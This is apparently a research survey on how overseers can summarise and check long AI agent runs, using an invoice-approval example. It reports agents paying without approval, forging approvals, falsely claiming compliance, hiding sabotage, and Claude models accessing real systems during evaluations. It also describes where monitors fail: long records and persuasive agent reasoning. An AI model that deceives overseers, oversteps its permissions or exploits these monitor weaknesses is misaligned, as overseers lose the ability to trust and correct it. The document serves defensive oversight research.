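If a summarizer keeps 70% of details at each level, only about 34% are left after three levels. A reader needs both the approved amount and the paid amount to see the violation in run A, and if each is kept or dropped independently, both would survive only about 12% of the time. To keep 90% of single details through three levels, each level would have to keep about 96.5%.

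In practice, the losses at each level of summary are unlikely to be independent, because a detail that looks important to one summarizer will often look important to the next. In the extreme case, every level keeps the same 70% of details, and 70% still reach the top. But the details needed to check whether an agent followed process rules often look unimportant, so summarizers may drop them more often than average at every level.

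An experiment on agents' memories gives a rough idea of the real rate. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, had a model summarize the conversation, and then asked for something the rule forbade. After four rounds of summarizing, the agents broke the rule 78% of the time. In Chen's main experiments, agents never broke a rule that had survived the summary. If that also held in the four-round test, at most 22% of the rules survived all four rounds, or about 68% per round.

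Summaries retain more when they are longer and when the input is shorter. When Chen cut the length limit for a summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Wang and colleagues varied the length of the input while the summaries stayed about the same length. Retention was about 90% for tool-use conversations of 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as the conversations grew toward 100,000 tokens.

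This favors many short segments over a few long ones. The 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues examined would yield 1,300 segments of 10,000 tokens. At 500 tokens each, their summaries would total 650,000 tokens, which some current models can read in one pass, so two levels might be enough. Another solution is to copy important details instead of rewriting them. If software copies the approved amount from level to level, $p$ is 1 for that detail, however many levels there are.

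### Evidence that summaries can help a monitor

However, some experiments suggest that a monitor can do better with summaries than with the full record. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents malicious tasks, such as adding a hidden user with full control of a computer, and tested whether monitors recognized the tasks as malicious. A Claude 4 Sonnet monitor that judged a Claude 4 Sonnet agent step by step, with access to the agent's reasoning, recognized 77% of the tasks as malicious. Hierarchical summarization improved on step-by-step monitoring by up to 13%, with a larger gain for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

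The finding is real but narrow. Runs lasted at most 15 steps, and the comparison covered one agent and two monitors. Every task was malicious, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. More importantly, the harm was the purpose of each task, so a summary that recorded only the result would still have revealed it, whereas in run A only the result looks fine.

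The ledger experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues are closer to an overseer's work because they test specific rules on both compliant and non-compliant runs. The table compares a 12-billion-parameter model's scores when it reads a ledger and when it reads the full run. As in the kernel study by King and colleagues, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the model had to judge | Prose ledger | Full run |
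|---|---|---|
| Office tasks: rules about a single action | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| Office tasks: rules that combine several facts | 0.777 | 0.703 |
| Customer service: rules worded without tool names | 0.920 | 0.769 |
| Computer use: sabotage | 0.770 | 0.896 |

The ledger was significantly better on four of the eight sets of rules, and there was no significant difference on the other four. Most of the gain on rules that combine facts came from a single rule, which forbade emails to anyone the user had not mentioned. Checking eight rules on one run took about a fifth as many tokens with the ledger as without it, including the tokens used to write the ledger. The ledger reduced total token use whenever there were at least two rules to check.

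A ledger can't contain more than the run it describes, so its advantage must come from being easier to read. When the researchers had the 12-billion-parameter model list the relevant actions before judging the full run, the difference was no longer significant. On some tests, including rules that required counting orders and adding up amounts, a 31-billion-parameter model did better with the full run than the smaller model did with the ledger. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger monitors that read long records well may gain less from a ledger.

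Ledgers did clearly worse than full runs when the evidence was in file contents, command outputs or the wording of messages. On two rules about private information and unrequested transactions, the ledger scored 0.127 lower than the full run. This matters for run C, where the agent lied to a colleague, and run D, where it broke a promise, because both violations depend on what a message said. A general-purpose ledger suits run A better.

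Ledgers were far from reliable even where they did best. With false alarms limited to about one compliant run in ten, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of the rules that combined facts. Given the full run, the small model caught 6% and the larger one caught 45%. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to make the writer leave something out.

### Learned compression of risk evidence

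Instead of telling a model what to keep, one can train it to keep whatever helps a monitor reach the right verdict. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compress a run into 16 *latent tokens*, which are lists of numbers that take the place of words inside a model. In slightly simplified notation:

$$S = C([E_\tau;\ q_1, \ldots, q_{16}])_{\text{last }16}, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma\left(w^\top R([E_\tau;\ W S])\right)$$

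$E_\tau$ is the run in numerical form. The compressor $C$ processes the run followed by 16 learned probes, $q_1$ to $q_{16}$, and its outputs at the 16 probe positions are the compressed evidence $S$. The matrix $W$ converts $S$ to the format used by a second model, the reader $R$, which receives the full run with the converted $S$ appended. A final layer with weights $w$ and the function $\sigma$ turn the reader's output into $\hat{p}$, the estimated probability that the run is unsafe. Training uses only a safe or unsafe label for each whole run, and the system learns from these labels which parts to compress.

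TRACE had the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks with each of the four base models that Hong and colleagues tested. With Qwen3-8B, it reached 91.6% on one benchmark, against 83.1% for a method that keeps a running text memory of safety evidence. On the other two, it led that method by only about one percentage point. When the researchers replaced the learned probes with random ones, accuracy on the first benchmark fell to 70.8%, so the 16 extra tokens alone don't explain the benefit.

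TRACE's score also dropped less as texts grew. It fell from about 79% to 76% as the context increased from nothing to more than 8,000 words, while the text-memory method's score fell from 78% to 55%. But the researchers had sorted the paragraphs by relevance instead of keeping their original order, so the test can't show whether the compressed evidence preserves the sequence of events. Also, 8,000 words is short compared with the runs that need summaries.

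For an overseer, the larger drawback is that people can't read the 16 tokens. TRACE might flag run A, but it couldn't show a manager that the approval was for $4,800. The monitor also still has to read the full run, which Hong and colleagues keep because compression loses details. Their design is best seen as a way to direct a monitor's attention, and a person would still need a written summary to understand the alarm.

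### Formats that protect the details

The ledger results are a reason for caution about fixed fields in written summaries. Ledgers with seven headings, including the state of the environment and a count of operations, kept fewer details together than plain prose did. In a test on the trained writers' ledgers, removing the list of actions cut the score from 0.901 to 0.685. Removing the overview of the request and the agent's actions made no real difference, although a busy reviewer would probably read that part first.

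Summary fields work better if they are based on the rules. For the approval rule, the summary can use the log's fields, such as the approved and paid amounts, and leave everything else in prose. An empty field is hard to overlook, whereas a summarizer can easily omit the approved amount from an accurate paragraph.

Ordinary code can fill many of these fields and compute the carried state, such as whether an invoice has a valid approval at the end of a segment. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues for tracking runs with deterministic algorithms, because a model that judges another model adds its own inconsistency to the agent's. In the customer service runs of Nagarajan and colleagues, a script that listed tool calls and their details scored 0.963 on rules about single actions, against 0.938 for the prose ledger. The script had a slight advantage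 because it could read details that were missing from half of the ledgers' source texts. On rules that combined facts, it scored 0.496, no better than guessing, because it left out the user's messages. It makes sense to use code to record payments and approvals, and a model to record promises and claims.

Once code or a summarizer has found a violation, later levels of summary should not be able to remove it. A **permanent flag** prevents removal by marking each higher level "violated" if any of its parts is. Software combines the flags without using a model. A person who finds a false alarm can add a correction beside the flag, so later reviewers see both.

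| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields for each rule | Leaving out an amount or who acted | A new rule may need a field that nobody included |
| Carried state computed by code | Losing the order of events or splitting a payment from its approval | The log may lack an event, such as an approval by phone |
| Permanent violation flag | Softening at higher levels | Nobody sets the flag in the first place |
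| Quoted evidence with event numbers | Invented or reworded evidence | The summarizer may leave out a quotation that matters |
| Explicit "cannot tell" | Treating missing evidence as compliance | Reviewers may start ignoring it if it appears too often |

A program can check a quotation by looking for the exact words in the cited event. The quotation should come from the approval record where possible, since a summarizer that relies on the agent's messages may adopt the agent's version of events. A "cannot tell" entry should specify the missing information, for example "no record of the approved amount".

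With these changes, the summaries of runs A and B no longer match:

| Field | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Supplier received $5,300, the correct amount | Supplier received $5,300, the correct amount |
| Approval rule | **Violated** | Followed |
| Approval | $4,800, by the accounts manager, event 17 | $5,300, by the accounts manager, event 30 |
| Change of amount | $4,800 to $5,300, by the agent, event 29 | $4,800 to $5,300, by the agent, event 16 |
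| Payment | $5,300, by the agent, event 41 | $5,300, by the agent, event 41 |
| Quoted evidence | Event 17: "Approved: invoice 2291, $4,800.00" | Event 30: "Approved: invoice 2291, $5,300.00" |
| Open promises | None | None |
| Events covered | 1 to 44, none missing | 1 to 44, none missing |

A one-sentence summary can still make the difference clear. "The manager approved $4,800, then the agent raised the amount to $5,300 and paid it" is only three words longer than the original summary, which fit both runs.

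The summary of run C needs another entry for the agent's claim. This entry would quote the message to the colleague, give its event number and state that the record contained no approval for $5,300 up to that point. In the summary of run D, the agent's promise to ask before emailing the supplier would be listed under open promises until the manager released the agent from it or the agent broke it.

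### When an agent condenses its own memory

Summaries can also cause violations. When software compacts an agent's history to make room, the model can no longer see the discarded information in that session, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). If the manager writes "Don't pay this supplier until Monday" and the compacted history omits it, the agent may unintentionally violate the instruction by paying on Friday.

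Something similar seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". Tom's Hardware reported that the agent started wiping the inbox and that two orders to stop had no effect. According to Fortune (2026), Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. Barrientos, in *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent*, attributes the failure to compaction.

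Wang and colleagues tested that explanation with an agent based on gpt-oss-120b and nearly the same instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the condensed history.

The instruction remained in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Chen found almost the same difference across several models, with violations in 38% of cases when the rule was missing from the condensed history and in none when it was present.

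In Chen's experiments, seven models together broke rules 30% of the time after one compaction and never before it. Rates after compaction ranged from zero for one model to 59% for two others. The difference came mainly from the model that wrote the summary. An agent using GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of cases with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If a company tests an agent and then has a different model condense its history, the tests cover only part of the system.

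Company-specific rules were the most vulnerable to compaction. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing private data, which models tend to follow without reminders. Compliance with a ban on purchases above $100 fell by 43 points. The rule that a manager must approve each invoice is similarly vulnerable, because a model is unlikely to guess it.

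The remedy is to keep instructions out of the text that the software condenses. Chen stored the rules separately and inserted them word for word after every compaction, which brought violations back to zero and used about 47 extra tokens. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Placing a rule in the system prompt also worked when the software left that prompt intact, but a manager who adds an instruction halfway through a run usually can't edit the system prompt.

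Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a list of constraints. The list retained over 90% of them, and agents that received it made the compliant choice on 93% to 96% of test questions. But an agent can break a rule it can still read. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For payments, it's safer to have the payment tool block any amount without a matching approval.

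An agent can't report an instruction it has lost, so the overseer's summarizer should work from the full record, never from the agent's condensed history. Keeping each condensed version in the log also helps, because a program can then compare it with the list of instructions in force and warn someone before the agent's next payment.

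## Checking the agent's own account of its run

The full record also contains the agent's own account of the run, in its reasoning trace, messages and final report. A summarizer that reads the whole record can inadvertently copy from that account. Suppose the agent in run A wrote "Approval is in place, so I can pay" before it paid $5,300. The summarizer might write "The agent confirmed approval before paying", although the only approval in the log is for $4,800.

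Deception partway through a run is the hardest violation to see once the end state is correct, because later events can remove the contradiction. In run A, the approved and paid amounts still differ when the run is over. In run C, the later approval makes the agent's false message to its colleague look true. The agent can then leave out the message and truthfully report that the manager approved $5,300 and the payment went out on time. A summary based on that report won't mention the false message.

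### How accurately agents report their own violations

Agents' reports leave out most of what the agents did, even in ordinary work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

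The reports also drifted toward the agents' plans. When an agent followed its plan, its report matched its actions, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. For example, an invoice agent that planned to get approval and then pay, but paid first, might report that it got approval first. The measure is coarse because it sorts actions into only six types, and it can't show whether an agent meant to mislead anyone.

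In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the reports that agents wrote after violations. They gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying without a required signature. The software pressed the agents to keep going until the task was done. A judge model then sorted the final reports from 178 violations. The table combines the results for all 12 models.

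| How the final report treated the violation | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that the agent had complied | 60 | 34% |
| Described the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
| Disclosed the violation and justified it | 43 | 24% |
| Disclosed the violation plainly | 24 | 13% |
| Left the violation out | 2 | 1% |

An overseer who knows the rule can spot a violation in the report if the agent describes the action openly, but needs the log to expose a false claim of compliance. Models differed widely in how often they made such claims. Muse Glimmer 30B did so in 12 of 19 reports, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. These shares are not general rates, because the sample includes no proprietary models and covers only violations that agents committed under pressure to continue but did not commit without it.

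In one of these runs, the agent forged an approval. A regulatory return still needed the chief financial officer's signature. The agent added a note that the officer had approved it by email, submitted the return, and presented the approval as fact in its report. An overseer who searched the notes for an approval would have found the forged note.

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) identified a warning sign of false reports. Some agents acted without permission and then asked for it as if they had not yet acted. If the answer was no, they could report that they had been unable to do the task, even though they had already done it. Among 1,081 violations by agents that had already read the fact that made the action unauthorized, the final report was false in 70% of cases with such a late request and 8% of those without one. Part of this gap comes from differences between models,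 since Muse Glimmer often made late requests and also gave false reports in about 70% of cases without them. After adjustment for model and task, the odds of a false report were still seven times as high when the agent had made a late request.

The violation is harder to spot when the manager grants a late request, because the approved and paid amounts then match and only the order of events reveals it.

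Agents can also deceive someone before committing a violation. Fayyazi and colleagues studied four older models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, on the customer service tasks in τ²-bench. Before 26% of 227 forbidden changes, the agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. This never happened before the 667 permitted changes. Such a false statement is therefore a good reason to look closely at the agent's next action, even if the statement seems harmless.

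### How Anthropic changed its reading of four incidents

Investigators with full access to the record can also rely too heavily on an agent's account. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations. The models were taking tests in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible.

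In their reasoning, the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic largely accepted this account. It wrote that the models had acted on a false belief, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. But it also said that one model, Claude Mythos 5, went further than it ideally should have.

Anthropic withdrew this reading in September, after finding a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The new assessment describes two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

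| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What Anthropic's later analysis suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | It read the evidence with a bias, and its stated belief explained little of what it did |
| Internal research model | They were simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped | It also read the evidence with a bias, and was lucky to stop |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | It never properly checked whether it had permission, but would usually hold back if told it had none |
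| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | It gave little thought to possible harm (preliminary assessment) |

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that a system was real, Anthropic first showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context, and asked whether the result came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results were probably real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled the evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation at 72% of its actions and did not address whether they were real at the other 27%.

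This comparison probably overstates the bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model had to raise the issue unprompted. The original model had also read that it had no internet access, which was a fair reason to expect a simulation. But those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. The internal research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, even while it was openly debating whether the internet was real.

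In the second test, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead with the plan about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. If it had acted because it believed the systems were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. The belief did have some effect, however. When a tool result included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

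The same method gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was a real company but within the scope of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it acted against the target (69% before, 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read and changed nothing. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero. The agent's stated reason does seem to have influenced its actions here.

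A company could run a similar test on run A with a simulated payment tool. It would restart the agent just before the payment and add a line saying that the approval covers only $4,800. If the agent still paid $5,300 in most reruns, "I thought the approval covered it" would be a poor explanation.

Reruns can also show how typical an agent's good behavior is. The July report noted with some optimism that the research model, the latest of the three, had stopped once it realized its target was real. When Anthropic restarted that model at the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The report's statement was true, but one run couldn't show how unusual that outcome was.

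Anthropic also paused copies of the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The answers depended heavily on when and how Anthropic asked. The model acknowledged possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers shortly after it chose the harmful plan, but almost never during a long stretch later. In another comparison, acknowledgments of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

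Contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of one belief, but they don't prove that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, and only weak hints of hidden doubt in the model's internal activations. An overseer checking for an unauthorized step doesn't need to settle whether the agent lied, because the step is unauthorized even if the agent believed it had permission.

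### Monitors persuaded by an agent's reasoning

Anthropic then tested whether a monitor that reads records after a run would have caught the incidents. The monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and so nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and the results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

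The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm. It flagged none of the tool calls or results, possibly because they didn't show clearly enough that anyone had been harmed. A company that always removed the reasoning would probably have missed this incident, though always including it would probably have meant missing the Mythos 5 incident.

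Other experiments strongly support reading the agent's reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025), monitors that read only the reasoning detected about 96% to 98% of misbehavior when the agents were under no pressure to hide it, while monitors that read only the actions detected 8% to 20%. Even GPT-4o mini, a weak model, did better with the reasoning alone than GPT-5 with both the reasoning and the actions. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that changes in training or scale could undermine this kind of monitoring.

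The agents' written reasoning explains why these results are consistent. A monitor can easily recognize a plan to break a rule, such as "The approval was for $4,800, but nobody will compare the amounts". But it may accept an argument that the rule doesn't apply, such as "The manager approved this invoice and the contract allows the charge, so the approval extends to it". The second agent may be sincere, in which case its reasoning contains no bad intention to detect.

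A monitor may accept a plausible but wrong argument even when it has the correct answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three OpenAI models to judge other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and a reference answer. Of 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect, the jury called only 4 incorrect. When Li and colleagues then required the jury to quote evidence from the code for each condition of a flaw, it accepted almost no analyses as correct, which suggests that stricter standards of evidence can replace missed errors with false alarms.

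### Reasoning that providers shorten

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked providers' documentation in May, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the raw text. Anthropic offered several display settings, but some of its models, including those in the Fable and Mythos families, omitted the reasoning by default. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning, and the median entry was 40 characters long.

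Li and colleagues warn that a provider's summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. That would matter in a case like that of Mythos 5, which wrote early in its run that what it saw looked like the real internet, then talked itself out of this at the next action. A summarizer could reasonably condense both steps to "The model concluded that it was in a simulation", and an overseer would lose some of the best evidence that the model had reason to stop.

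Li and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries shown for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that one summary of work on a mathematics problem kept only the closing remarks about how to format the answer. A short summary could still keep every mention of a rule, so length alone doesn't show how much useful evidence is lost. But a provider's summarizer has no information about which rules a particular customer cares about.

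Missing reasoning also limits what researchers can conclude. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined agents that cheated on coding tasks. In 34% of the cheating runs, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. For GPT-5.6 and Gemini, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, so they treated their counts of what those agents knew as lower bounds.

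An overseer can apply the same logic to a single run. An admission in shortened reasoning is useful evidence. If the shortened reasoning contains no sign that the agent knew about a rule, the overseer should record "cannot tell" for whether it knew.

### Matching claims to the log

An overseer can check an agent's account against the log only if the agent hasn't altered the log. So far, agents seem to have left most of the evidence in place. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organization METR, at one count listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught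 all 44 cases.

The catalogue is not a representative sample. METR chose 18 cases from its own tests because they looked interesting, took 24 from public documents and received 2 anonymously from companies. An agent that successfully hid its actions would also be unlikely to appear in it. The catalogue began as part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which companies could withhold information and withdraw without public notice.

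*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI had falsified recorded tool calls on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. This is another reason to keep the log where the agent can't alter it.

With such a log, the overseer can start by listing the agent's claims. The list should include claims from messages sent during the run as well as from the final report, or it will miss the false statement in run C. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich divide claims into three kinds that need different evidence. A claim that the agent did something needs a matching action. A claim that it didn't do something needs a complete log with no such action. A claim about an outcome, such as "all tests pass", needs an action that checked the outcome. In one of their examples,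 an agent claimed that all tests passed after running commands that only searched the test files.

The table applies this to claims that the agents in the four invoice runs might make.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, final report: "I paid the approved amount" | Approval of the same invoice and amount before the payment | False: the approval was for $4,800 |
| Run B, final report: "The supplier has received the money" | A check of the payment's status after the agent paid | Cannot tell: the agent made no such check |
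| Run C, message to a colleague: "The manager has approved $5,300" | An approval that the agent had seen before it sent the message | False when sent |
| Run D, final report: "I didn't contact the supplier without asking" | A complete log in which the manager's agreement comes before any email to the supplier | False: the agent emailed without asking |

A program should do as much of the matching as possible, because models can accept claims too readily. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used exact matching first and sent the remaining claims to a model. When they checked 99 of the model's decisions by hand, they accepted only 36% of the claims, while the model had accepted 67%. One precaution is to make the model cite an event number for every claim it accepts. A program can then confirm that the event exists and came before the claim, and a person can quickly check whether it supports the claim.

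Matching claims to actions can't reveal what the agent never mentioned. If the agent in run A reports only that it paid $5,300, the log will support that claim. The overseer should also list the payments, changes of amount and outgoing messages in the log and mark those that the report leaves out. Most omissions will be harmless, but an unmentioned payment is worth checking. The rule checks still have to run on the log, whatever the agent claims.

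The next step is to summarize actions separately from reasoning. One summarizer reads the instructions, tool calls, results and messages, but not the reasoning trace, and records whether the agent followed each rule. It treats the agent's messages as claims to check, since they can be as persuasive as the reasoning trace. A second summarizer reads the reasoning trace and notes what the agent knew, intended and doubted. If either finds a possible violation, the run goes to a reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor used this way would probably have caught the Mythos 5 incident from the actions and the research model's incident from the reasoning.

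Flagging actions without considering the agent's reasoning will produce some extra false alarms, because the reasoning often explains why an action that looks strange is permitted. For example, raising an invoice by $500 looks suspicious until the reviewer learns that the contract allows a delivery charge. The reviewer can use the agent's explanation to find the relevant clause, but should clear the flag only after reading the contract. The explanation also doesn't replace a required approval that the agent never obtained.

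### Asking direct questions

When the record is unclear, the overseer can ask the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage of a training pipeline, mentioned earlier, shows how much the wording of the question can matter. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran this simulated scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized action once, and the other ten models never did.

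In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini reported that the job had completed successfully with no operational errors. It admitted the change only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files, whether the summary left out any local changes, and whether the team could treat the run as the one they had reviewed. Gemini later explained that these questions had left it "no room to lie by omission". In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini said that the scenario might be a test, so its behavior in real work could differ.

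Specific questions also worked better on Claude Opus 4.7. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorized to access the real company's system, its answer was yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, its answer was every time that the authorization did not. For the payment in run A, a better question than "Did you have approval?" is "Which approval covers the payment of $5,300, who gave it, and for what amount?"

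For run C, the overseer could ask, "When you told your colleague that the manager had approved $5,300, what had you seen that showed this?" For run D, the question might be, "What did you promise during this run, and did you keep each promise?" The second question can help find promises that the summarizer missed, though an agent whose history has been condensed may not be able to answer it.

An admission isn't always reliable either, because a leading question can prompt one. Anthropic told the internal research model that it had explained away evidence against its view, then asked whether that was biased. In every answer, the model at least partly conceded that it was. Some of those concessions may have been agreement with the questioner, although the earlier tests gave independent evidence of bias. Newer models may be more forthcoming. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos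 5.1 about the Mythos 5 run as if it were their own, they admitted bias at or near 100% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5.

It helps to ask the same question in several ways, and to ask copies of the agent paused at different points in the run. The overseer should add each answer to the list of claims and look for the event that supports it. If the agent in run A answers "AP-88, from the accounts manager, for $5,300", a program can look up AP-88 and find that the amount is $4,800.

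## Dividing review between summaries and full records

A program can look up AP-88 in a moment, but someone first has to suspect run A. A company with 1,000 agent runs a day can't question every agent, so most runs will get a quick check and a few a close reading. One could object that this division is unnecessary because a model can read every record in full. This would cost about $100 for the 13-million-token run that Pilditch and colleagues examined, and no summarizer could leave out an approved amount.

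This would settle the matter if models noticed as much in long records as they do in short ones. So far, they don't.

### What monitors miss in long records

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors. They added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work to the start of records in which a coding agent did something subtly dangerous, such as disabling a firewall. They had adjusted each monitor's instructions so that fewer than 2% of clean records set off an alarm. With the harmless work added, the monitors missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often. A monitor's miss rate can rise thirtyfold only if it started at about 3% or less, so the monitor with the largest relative increase is not necessarily the worst.

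Detection also depended on where the action appeared in the record. The researchers inserted more obvious attacks, such as a command that sends the user's data to an outside address, at different points in a long record, and the monitors had the most trouble detecting those in the middle. In the firewall test, the detection rate for a model that answered without reasoning first fell to 5% when 500,000 tokens of harmless work came before the action and 100,000 came after it. The rate fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking.

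Martin and Roger found two partial remedies. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for dangerous actions helped with the obvious attacks, but not with the firewall cases when there were 300,000 tokens on either side of them. Having the monitor review the whole transcript so far at several points during the run also helped, because one of the checks then comes soon after the action. But the monitor rereads the earlier text at each check, so ten evenly spaced checks process 5.5 times as many tokens as a single check at the end.

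In these tests, each dangerous action took up only a short stretch of the record. To see the violation in run A, a monitor has to connect the payment with the approval, and in a long run the two could be hundreds of thousands of tokens apart. Martin and Roger suspect that such cases would be even harder for monitors.

Newer models also seem to struggle, even on much shorter records. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitors saw each session up to the objection and had to identify the decision and cite the evidence for it. On average, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42% of the longest third, where a typical record had about 86,000 tokens. Longer sessions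 may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

One likely reason for the decline is that a monitor looking for the critical error has to pass over many similar-looking ones, and longer runs contain more of them. *TRAJDEBUG* reports 381 errors in 50 failed runs, with only one critical error per run. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331.

Some monitors handle length much better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns, giving them a rule and a second session for comparison. Two were almost perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict this. A company therefore can't choose a monitor for day-long runs by testing it on short ones.

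### Giving the monitor less to read

If long records make monitoring harder, showing the monitor less might help. *Less Is More for Monitors* reports that, in three test environments where agents tried to commit sabotage, monitors often detected more of it when they saw less of the agent's reasoning and actions. The paper also introduces a two-stage system in which one monitor picks out relevant excerpts from the run and another scores only those excerpts. On a coding benchmark with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, this system detected 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method. In other settings it did better than the alternatives or about as well. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, and stronger monitors may gain less.

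This kind of filtering differs from summarizing because the first monitor selects passages without rewriting them. An approval for "$4,800.00" reaches the second monitor with that exact amount. The first monitor can still leave out something important. If it keeps the change and the payment but drops the approval, the second monitor can't tell run A from run B. But a person can open the full record at any excerpt and read what came before.

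Extracting facts into a list can help too. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, had models rate how suspicious bank-transfer runs were, from 1 to 5. In some runs the agent broke a rule, for example by paying out of funds that the user had ruled out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave violating runs almost the same scores as clean ones once records passed 50,000 tokens. When one model first listed the relevant facts and another judged the list, the gap between violating and clean runs stayed above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

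The comparison gives the list an advantage, however, because the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each of the four kinds of violation, while the ordinary monitor got one general prompt. Under that general prompt, actions without explicit authorization did not count as suspicious, so a monitor that followed it would pass run A no matter how short the record was.

In some runs, the agent split a large forbidden payment into three payments of $3,100. The first model listed them so neutrally that the second sometimes missed the pattern. A running total would have shown that together they exceeded the limit.

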